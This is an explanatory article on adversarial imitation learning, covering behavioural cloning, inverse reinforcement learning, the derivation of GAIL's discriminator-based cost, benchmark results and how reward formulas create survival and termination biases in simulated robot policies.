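# Adversarial imitation learning and its opaque learned cost

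## What is imitation learning, and why would it need a cost?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person but can be another program. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe, which are common in robotics. An early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project of the late 1980s in which a neural network learned to steer a vehicle from images of the road. The network had one hidden layer of five units, and it drove across North America (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*).

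Adversarial imitation learning adds a second neural network, which learns to tell an expert's behaviour from that of the program imitating the expert. The program gets a better score the more its behaviour passes for the expert's. That score works as a cost, a number that measures how bad a piece of behaviour is. Nobody wrote this cost down, and it can't simply be read off the network.

### States, actions and rewards

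Suppose a simulated robot has to learn to walk. Its state s at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the height of its torso, and its action a is a set of torques on those joints. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and today it is nearly always a neural network. The simulator's physics then produces the next state s' according to the dynamics, P(s'|s,a), which may involve chance. Repeating these steps produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Demonstrations are trajectories of the expert, with no scores attached.

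Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a policy when scores exist. The robot tries actions, a reward function scores each step, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. A designer might reward forward speed and subtract points for a fall. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Later steps usually count for less, because the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and the sum over an endless walk stays finite.

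Writing a good reward function is hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane preference, distance from pedestrians and more, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence.

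### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. It splits the demonstrations into state-action pairs and trains the policy to predict the action from the state, much as one would train a network to label photographs. If the actions are joint torques, the training error can be the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. If the policy chooses among a few options, the error is usually −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability.

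When the policy acts on its own, it will sometimes be slightly wrong. Santana (2025) lists many reasons in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, including too small a network, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and an expert who hesitates or overshoots. Suppose the walking robot leans a little too far forward. The expert never leaned like that, so the demonstrations don't show how to straighten up. The robot's next action is therefore likely to be worse, and the state after it even less like those in the demonstrations. The mismatch between training states and encountered states is usually called covariate shift, and the growth of the mistakes is called compounding error.

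*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how far mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability of a mistake in the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, one would expect Tε of them. But a single mistake can throw the policy off for all the remaining steps, so the worst case is of order T²ε. For a walk of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, one would expect 0.1 mistakes without after-effects and as many as 100 with them. Some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger to reduce it. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the states it reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the expert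 can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the worst case then grows only in proportion to T. DAgger requires the expert to remain available during training.

Researchers still dispute how bad compounding error is in general. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced part of the quadratic growth to the choice of training error. With the logarithmic error, cloning need not require more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the network can represent the expert, and the same network acts at every step. In their test on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the walk.

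In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a bleaker result for machines whose actions vary continuously, as joint torques do. Even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is a worst case, so it does not contradict the Walker2d experiment. But it shows that the guarantee from the logarithmic error has limits, because the guarantee assumes the imitator can match the expert more closely than is possible when a deterministic expert's actions are continuous.

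Despite these problems, Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control today relies mainly on cloning, usually with action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without looking again. In two of their simulated manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely even with an unlimited stream of fresh demonstrations, while policies that used chunks of 25 actions worked. One possible explanation is that chunking reduces compounding error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that it does, but that human demonstrators' delayed reactions and an effect similar to averaging over several policies also help explain the benefit.

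### Inferring what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy on that cost. Its advantage is that a cost can score states that no demonstration contains. A robot that has leaned too far can practise straightening up in the simulator, and the cost will score each attempt. This practice is essential because the negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner never interacts with the environment.

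Many costs fit the same demonstrations. A cost of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, the expert's included. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the surplus by borrowing a principle from statistics: among the explanations that match the data, take the one that commits itself to nothing further, which is the one with the highest entropy, or randomness. A later version of the idea, maximum causal entropy, is the one that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adopted. In their notation it chooses the cost function c that solves

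maximise over c: [ min over π of ( E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) ) ] − E_expert[c(s,a)]

Here E_π[c(s,a)] is the expected total discounted cost of policy π, and E_expert[c(s,a)] is the expert's. H(π) is the causal entropy, the discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over the policy's trajectory. For a given cost, the inner part of the formula finds the policy with the lowest expected cost after subtracting a bonus for randomness. The outer part then adjusts the cost to make the expert's expected cost as low as possible relative to that policy's. "Causal" means that the entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each based on what the agent knows at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that ordinary entropy would also include the randomness of the environment, in which case a walking robot could increase its bonus by moving onto slippery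 ground.

The inner minimisation made the older algorithms slow because it is a complete reinforcement learning problem that must be solved again whenever the cost changes. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy to the optimum of that reward, compares it with the expert and repeats. Their driving experiments took 30 such rounds. Ziebart and colleagues needed a sweep over the possible routes for each update of the cost. This was practical even on a Pittsburgh road network of more than 300,000 segments, because they had the map. A walking robot has no map of where each torque will lead, so each update would require another round of trial and error in the simulator.

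### A cost that a person can read

Slow as they were, these algorithms produced costs that one could inspect. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w holds one weight for each. In their driving simulator the features recorded which lane the car was in, whether it was off the road, and how far away the nearest car in its lane was. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm found weights for each style. Some of those weights, rounded, were:

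| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

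The weight on collisions is negative for the careful driver, strongly positive for the nasty one and near zero for the one who ignored the traffic. Oddities are just as easy to spot. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, yet the two weights are almost equal. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is about twelve times the penalty for leaving it on the right. The stated style didn't include this difference, but the demonstrator had occasionally used the right verge and never the left. Ziebart and colleagues learned costs for types of turn and types of road from the routes of 25 taxi drivers, and made them even more concrete by expressing them in seconds.

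Let μ(π) be the list of each feature's discounted total over a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories of policy π. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's total reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert, even if it never finds the right weights. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm might not find them.

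All of this depends on the designer picking the right features, which is feasible for highway driving. For a walking robot, torso height and forward speed are obvious candidates, but it is much less obvious which quantities distinguish a sound gait from a lurch with the same average height and speed. Ho and Ermon tested two feature-matching methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and both produced policies that did worse than choosing actions at random. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, cloning never got above 60% of expert performance. The comparison may be unfair to cloning, though, because Ho and Ermon used few, short demonstrations. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) places these benchmarks in an easy class, where the policy network can represent the expert and cloning succeeds given enough data.

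### Comparing behaviour without choosing features

One way out is to compare everything. The occupancy measure of a policy, ρ_π(s,a), records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

A simplified version of the walking robot has two states, upright and fallen. It starts upright. A short step is always safe, a long stride topples it half the time, and once it falls it stays down. With γ = 0.8, the discounted visits to the two states add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the expert takes a long stride one time in eight, it falls with probability 1/16 at each step while upright. Its discounted time upright is the sum of (0.8 × 15/16)^t = 0.75^t from t = 0, which is 4. A learner that takes a long stride half the time falls with probability 1/4 per step, so its discounted time upright is the sum of 0.6^t, which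 is 2.5.

| State and action | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, long stride | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Upright, short step | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Fallen, lying still | 1 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the consequences of the learner's own choices, which cloning leaves out of its training error. The table also gives the total for any cost function, which is the sum of each entry times the cost of its state-action pair. If each step on the ground costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expert's total is 1 and the learner's is 2.5. The policy can be recovered from the table too, since 0.5 out of 4 gives the expert's one stride in eight. Two policies with the same occupancy measure can differ only in states they never reach.

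A real robot has far too many states for such a table, and a handful of demonstrations would leave most of it blank. The remaining option is to compare a set of samples from the expert with a set from the learner. Image generation had faced a similar problem, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the generative adversarial network to solve it. A generator network turns random numbers into images, and a classifier estimates whether each image it receives is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the generator so that the classifier makes more errors. If the classifier can do no better than chance, no matter how well it is trained, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and nobody has had to define what makes an image realistic. GAIL, the method of Ho and Ermon, replaces the generator with a policy.

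Ho and Ermon started from a doubt about inverse reinforcement learning. Its algorithms spent most of their computing time learning a cost function, which still does not tell a robot how to act, and researchers often judged the result only by the robot's actions. If the aim is to act like the expert, they asked, "why, then, must we learn a cost function"?

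## How does a discriminator become a cost?

Ho and Ermon first worked out which policy results from inferring a cost by inverse reinforcement learning and then training a policy on it. That policy can be described without mentioning the cost, and GAIL searches for it directly. The algorithm still uses a classifier as a cost, but only to steer the policy during training.

### From a penalty on costs to a distance between policies

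The derivation starts from the maximum causal entropy formula of the previous section. Older methods restricted the cost to a weighted sum of features, whereas Ho and Ermon allow any function of state and action. With that much freedom and only a few demonstrations, the cost can overfit by making the recorded state-action pairs cheap and everything else expensive. To prevent this they subtract a regulariser ψ(c), a penalty on the cost function as a whole. It has to be convex, which means that the penalty on a blend of two cost functions never exceeds the same blend of their penalties. The problem becomes

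maximise over c: −ψ(c) + [ min over π of ( E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) ) ] − E_expert[c(s,a)]

The central result is Proposition 3.2 (numbered 3.1 in the conference version). If reinforcement learning then trains a policy to the optimum of this cost, it arrives at the policy that solves

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, defined as

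ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c: [ Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) × c(s,a) − ψ(c) ]

The sum runs over all state-action pairs and equals the learner's total cost minus the expert's. So ψ* is the largest value that this difference, minus the penalty for the cost function used, can take over all cost functions. It works as a distance between two tables of visits, and the choice of ψ determines which distance.

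The proof uses the expression E_π[c] − E_expert[c] − H(π) − ψ(c), which is maximized over the cost and minimized over the policy. Because the expression is concave in the cost and convex in the occupancy measure, both orders of optimization lead to the same saddle point. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at that point, and reinforcement learning on that cost then finds the policy. Choosing the policy first gives the second problem, in which the cost appears only inside ψ*.

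### Costs as prices

The meaning of the cost is clearest when there is no penalty at all, so that ψ is constant. Any mismatch with the expert, however small, then makes ψ* infinite, because a cost function can put an arbitrarily large number on the pair where the tables differ. The learner therefore has to match the expert exactly, and the problem becomes

maximise over π: H(π), subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a

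A standard way to solve a problem with constraints is to drop them and charge for violations instead. Each constraint gets a price, called a Lagrange multiplier or dual variable, and the right prices are those at which the constraints hold anyway. Ho and Ermon showed that the costs found by inverse reinforcement learning are exactly these multipliers. The cost c(s,a) is what the learner pays for one more visit to that pair, and its level is whatever keeps the learner at the expert's number of visits. The expert's goal appears nowhere in the problem. (In the conference version, Ho and Ermon add the condition that the expert visits every pair at least occasionally.)

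In the two-state robot example from the previous section, the expert takes a long stride one time in eight while upright. With the bonus for randomness included, one set of costs that makes this behavior optimal is 2.08 for a long stride, 0.13 for a short step and 0 for lying on the ground. Someone who read these costs as a description of the expert's goal would conclude that falling over is harmless and long strides are bad.

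But each long stride leads, on average, to two discounted visits to the ground, whatever the policy, so adding 2 to the cost of a ground visit and subtracting 4 from the cost of a stride leaves every policy's total unchanged. In the new list, a ground visit costs 2 and a stride costs −1.92, so the stride is now rewarded. Both lists produce the expert's behaviour exactly, but only the new one penalizes falling.

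In the price view, the older algorithms search for the right prices by repeatedly adjusting the cost and retraining the policy. Optimisation theorists call this procedure dual ascent.

### The penalty that produces a classifier

Exact matching is useless in practice because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that the recordings happen to miss. It would also require one constraint for every state-action pair.

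At the other extreme, ψ can be zero for costs that are weighted sums of a few chosen features, with limits on the weights, and infinite for all other costs. This gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, where ψ* is the distance between the average features of learner and expert. A different limit on the weights gives Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's game-theoretic method, which uses only the feature on which the learner does worst compared with the expert. Both methods can train large policy networks, but the chosen features limit how well the learner can imitate the expert.

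GAIL uses a penalty between these extremes. It allows every cost function that is negative everywhere, and its size depends on the costs of the expert's own state-action pairs:

ψ(c) = E_expert[ g(c(s,a)) ], where g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x) for x < 0

The function g is smallest at x = −0.69. It grows slowly as the cost becomes more negative and without limit as the cost approaches zero, so a cost function that makes the expert's behaviour look expensive incurs a large penalty. The formula looks arbitrary until one puts it into the definition of ψ*. The terms −ρ_E × c and +ρ_E × c cancel, which leaves

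ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c: Σ [ ρ_π(s,a) × c(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) × log(1 − e^c(s,a)) ]

Now write the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. Then 1 − e^c is simply D, and the problem turns into

max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] + E_expert[log D(s,a)]

This is the standard objective for training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert, so finding the worst-case cost is the same task as training a discriminator.

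For each pair, the best possible D is the expert's share of all visits, ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Its values in the two-state example are as follows.

| State and action | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Best D | Cost log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, long stride | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.29 | −0.34 |
| Upright, short step | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.74 | −1.34 |
| Fallen, lying still | 1 | 2.5 | 0.29 | −0.34 |

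Striding and lying on the ground get the same cost because the learner does both 2.5 times as often as the expert. The discriminator cannot identify which of the two the expert was trying to avoid.

With the best D in place, the classification objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant shift and scaling. To compute this divergence, one averages the two distributions and adds up how far each lies from the average, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the expected log ratio of two probabilities). In the form that Ho and Ermon use, it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 log 2, about 1.39, for distributions that never overlap. For the robot in the table it is 0.21. GAIL's full problem is then

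minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. Since the divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures agree, a perfect solution with λ = 0 imitates the expert exactly, whatever the expert was doing.

### The algorithm

GAIL represents both the policy and the discriminator as neural networks and works from samples. It starts with random networks and repeats three steps:

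1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, so that D rises on the expert's state-action pairs and falls on the policy's.
3. Score the new trajectories with the cost log(1 − D) and take one reinforcement learning step that makes cheap behaviour more likely.

In the third step, an action's score is the total discounted cost of everything that follows it. This is how GAIL deals with compounding error, because an action that looks harmless in itself gets a high cost if it leads to states the expert never visits. The step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones. An image generator can learn directly from the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, but GAIL's policy receives only a number because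 the simulator's physics lies between an action and its consequences.

Ho and Ermon's original paper labels the policy's data 1 and the expert's 0, the reverse of the convention used here. Their D is 1 − D in the notation used here, and their cost, log D, is log(1 − D). Later papers often reverse Ho and Ermon's labels, sometimes partway through. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) states the objective with the policy labelled 1 but then uses the reward −log(1 − D), which makes sense only if the expert is labelled 1. A programmer who combined the two literally would reward the policy for looking unlike the expert. The reward −log(1 − D) is only one of several formulas in use.

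Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function", and the two-state robot shows why. Under the costs in the table above, the expert's total is −5.18 and the learner's is −2.93, so the learner should move towards short steps. But a policy that takes only short steps has the lowest total of all, −6.68, which beats the expert without imitating it. Long strides and falls would then appear only in the expert's data, so the next discriminator would assign extremely low costs to both, including lying on the ground. The cost is a useful guide for a small change to the current policy, after which it needs an update.

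### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three small, classic reinforcement learning tasks (cartpole, acrobot and mountain car) and on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Five of the MuJoCo tasks involve making a simulated body run or walk, and the sixth, Reacher, involves moving an arm to a target. Each task had a true cost function, which Ho and Ermon used to train the expert policies with TRPO but withheld from the imitators. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The imitators received 1 to 10 demonstrations on the classic tasks, 4 to 25 on most MuJoCo tasks, and 80, 160 or 240 on Humanoid.

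The baselines were cloning, feature matching and the game-theoretic method, all with the same policy network of two hidden layers with 100 units each. The last two also got the same amount of practice in the simulator as GAIL. These are the average scores on the five locomotion tasks with the smallest number of demonstrations, where higher is better:

| Task (demonstrations) | Random actions | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL | Expert |
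|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on these five tasks, whatever the number of demonstrations, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. On Humanoid, it matched the expert every time, while behavioral cloning's raw score rose from 1,397 to only 5,661 as the number of demonstrations tripled.

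On Ant, where the two methods with linear costs did worse than random actions, more demonstrations did not help. Feature matching's score fell from −2,053 with 4 demonstrations to −5,122 with 25, which suggests that the problem was the features rather than a shortage of data. Ho and Ermon argue that these methods have to express the expert's behaviour as a cost built from the given features. If no such cost explains the behaviour, a policy can do well on every such cost and still not resemble the expert. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper, so the failure depends on the task.

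Reacher is an exception, where cloning matched or beat GAIL. With 4 demonstrations, cloning scored −11 against the expert's −4, while GAIL scored −67, worse than the −43 of random actions. A small bonus for randomness (λ = 0.001) improved GAIL's score to −32. The two methods were level with 11 demonstrations, and cloning was slightly ahead with 18. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three classic control tasks, but in their results feature matching scored slightly higher on mountain car in three of four cases.

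Two features of the experiments make cloning look worse than it is. First, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out, Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory to make the task harder. With full trajectories, cloning is competitive with GAIL. Second, the averages on the locomotion tasks cover 50 trajectories but apparently only one trained policy per setting, so they are subject to training luck, and some look like noise. On Walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18. GAIL still has a large advantage when data are very scarce, and other researchers have found it too. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) gave several methods three expert trajectories each on three MuJoCo tasks. Cloning fell behind GAIL as they raised the discount factor, which gives later steps more weight.

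### The price in practice runs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the simulator. Ho and Ermon used 25 million state-action pairs of practice for each of the four smaller walking and running bodies, and 75 million for Humanoid. That is about as much as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost. Four demonstrations contain 200 state-action pairs, so a smaller body trained on four demonstrations used about 125,000 practice pairs for each expert pair. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need two weeks of nonstop practice to collect 25 million pairs, and it would begin with random movements. Cloning needs no practice, and Ho and Ermon suggested using it to initialise the policy.

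Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the practice needed by an average factor of ten. Their method stores all past transitions and keeps learning from them, while the original method discards its trajectories after each update. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, rather than with the current policy alone, as the derivation assumes. Reweighting the old data would correct this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate, and training worked well without them.

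### What a finite set of demonstrations guarantees

The derivation assumes that the expert's occupancy measure is known, but GAIL has only samples of it. Early theory compared GAIL with cloning without accounting for this limitation. The effective length of the task is the total discounted weight of all steps, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Xu and colleagues proved that the loss of GAIL grows only in proportion to this length, whereas the worst-case loss of cloning grows with the square of the length, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. The bound for GAIL assumes that training has already made the occupancy measures similar, which is harder than achieving a low error on the expert's own states, and Xu and colleagues did not conclude that GAIL is better overall.

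Two finite samples of continuous states almost never share a point, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum even if the same policy produced both. A discriminator flexible enough to memorise the demonstrations could always tell the two samples apart. GAIL can work only because real discriminators are less flexible than that, so the guarantees concern a weaker distance, which is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in a given class can produce.

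*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that a policy that matches the demonstrations in this sense comes close to matching the expert, provided the class is not too rich. With n trajectories of T steps, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nT). The proof assumes that states far apart in a trajectory are almost independent.

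A class that is too simple is no good either. If it contains only constant functions, every policy matches the expert perfectly. The bound of Xu and colleagues contains both sides of the trade-off:

expert's value − learner's value ≤ ‖r‖ / (1 − γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The three errors come from the limits of the policy network, the finite samples and incomplete training. A richer class of discriminators increases the estimation error but lowers the factor ‖r‖, which measures the total weight needed to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators. The bound gives no guarantee if no such sum exists, but it doesn't require training to find the true reward. In experiments, a moderate penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output worked better than no penalty or a strong one, as this trade-off would suggest.

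*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason, which fits the locomotion tasks, why a handful of trajectories can be enough for a walk of 1,000 steps. In some problems, a wrong action can lead to a bad state with no way out, as a fall does for the two-state robot. For a variant of GAIL with a different distance and a finite number of states, the total loss in such problems stays below a constant however long the task is. The learner also has to match the expert's state visits at later steps, which it can do only by staying out of the bad state. This requirement can determine the right action even in states that no demonstration covers. The advantage disappears when the states have no connection with one another, because later steps then carry no information about earlier ones. The worst-case loss in those problems grows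 in proportion to the length of the task.

More recent work counts how many demonstrations and how much practice a method needs to come within ε of the expert. These are the worst-case rates for general function classes such as neural networks, leaving out all other factors:

| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with logarithmic error | Deterministic | 1/ε | None |
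| Cloning with logarithmic error | Any | 1/ε² | None |
| Adversarial, with a learned model of the dynamics | Any | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Adversarial, with penalties on reward and policy | Any | 1/ε (penalised objective) | 1/ε (penalised objective) |

The first two rows come from Foster and colleagues. The third row is the adversarial method from Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. By this measure it has no advantage over cloning, and it also needs practice. But the table omits a factor that can favor it. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows with the size of the set of possible policies, while the adversarial method depends on the size of the set of possible rewards. This is because it learns the dynamics from practice and needs demonstrations only to determine the reward. If the possible rewards are much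 simpler than the policies, it can need far fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the practice that any method needs, and this bound shrinks quickly as the number of demonstrations grows.

The last row comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. They penalise large rewards and any move by the policy away from a reference policy, which can be a cloned one. Halving ε then requires twice as many demonstrations and practice runs instead of four times as many, even if the expert acts partly at random. But ε here measures the shortfall on the penalised objective, not the task itself, so the row is not directly comparable with the others. Zhou and colleagues also note that the success of cloning rules out any general claim that imitation requires practice in the environment.

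## How does the reward formula change what the policy learns?

The designer must choose a formula to turn the discriminator's output, a probability D, into a reward. GAIL's cost log(1 − D) corresponds to the reward −log(1 − D). Other researchers use log D, or log D − log(1 − D), which comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 method meant to recover a reusable reward. All three formulas rise with D, so each gives a higher reward to the state-action pair that the discriminator rates as more like the expert's, but policies trained with different formulas on the same discriminator can learn opposite behaviour.

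### Signs and slopes

For the best possible discriminator, D/(1 − D) is the density ratio, which is how often the expert visits a pair divided by how often the policy does. The difference formula is the logarithm of that ratio. In the table below, the ratios 0.4 (long strides and lying on the ground) and 2.8 (short steps) come from the two-state robot.

| Density ratio | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
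|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 | −4.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.34 | −1.25 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 0.74 | 1.34 | −0.31 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.62 | −0.01 | 4.61 |

The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative, and log D − log(1 − D) changes sign where expert and policy visit a state-action pair equally often. If the log of the density ratio rises by a small amount x, −log(1 − D) rises by about D·x, log D by about (1 − D)·x, and log D − log(1 − D) by x. Because −log(1 − D) is nearly flat when D is near 0, it hardly separates bad behaviour from terrible behaviour, and it mostly draws the policy towards things it does too rarely. log D is steepest when D is near 0, so the policy learns mainly to stop doing what it does too often.

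Each formula also corresponds to a distance between the two occupancy measures. For −log(1 − D) it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that the difference formula minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the log ratio of the policy's visits to the expert's, averaged over the policy's own visits, and it becomes infinite if the policy does anything that the expert never does. For log D the answer comes from image generation. According to *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020), a generator trained on log D approximately minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average of real and generated data to the real data. That behaves much like the reverse divergence and tends to produce good images with little variety.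 The same algebra applies to a policy. (Ghasemipour and colleagues call log D the GAIL reward, so their remarks about GAIL's incentives describe log D.)

These correspondences determine a reward only up to a constant. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) derives −log(1 − D) − log 2 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and log D − log(1 − D) − 1 for the reverse divergence, then drops the constants. Dropping them is harmless if every episode has the same length, because a constant then changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. The proof by Ghasemipour and colleagues assumes equal lengths, or a fixed probability of ending at each step. In many tasks, though, the policy can influence when the episode ends.

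### What the end of an episode is worth

Simulators often stop an episode early, for instance when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. The policy then collects no more reward, which is equivalent to receiving zero for every remaining step. Zero is the worst possible reward under −log(1 − D) but the best possible under log D.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere. One policy keeps the episode going for 50 steps and another ends it after 10. Without discounting, their totals are:

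| Reward formula | Per step | 50 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.693 | 34.7 | 6.9 |
| log D | −0.693 | −34.7 | −6.9 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula favours the long episode and the second favours the short one, even without any information about the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

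Training the discriminator properly does not necessarily remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal. A second policy steps back from the middle to the start once before it goes to the goal. The best discriminator between the two policies outputs 0.5 for the step from start to middle, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour earns 2.44 because the step back, which earns nothing, lets the policy collect the first reward twice.

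Jena and colleagues take this further with an imaginary discriminator that identifies every expert action and gives it a reward of R, while any other action gets 0. One step before the goal, the policy can finish and collect R, or it can alternate forever between a non-expert action and an expert one. Alternating is worth almost 50R at γ = 0.99, and it is better than finishing for any γ above 0.618. If each non-expert action earns −R instead of 0, which is roughly how the difference formula works, alternating is worth about −0.5R at γ = 0.99, so finishing is better.

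The difference formula is less neutral in practice than in theory. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy, so D starts well below 0.5 on the policy's data and nearly all early rewards are negative. The policy may then learn to end episodes quickly before it has learned anything about the expert.

### When the rules do the teaching

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a policy could learn from the bias alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator at 0.5, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.693 per step. The policy scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. Staying upright keeps the episode going and is also a good part of the task.

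Some of GAIL's success on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid may come from the termination rule, because these tasks end the episode after a fall and Ho and Ermon's cost gives a positive reward at every step. HalfCheetah, where GAIL also matched the expert, is better evidence for the learned reward because its episodes have a fixed length.

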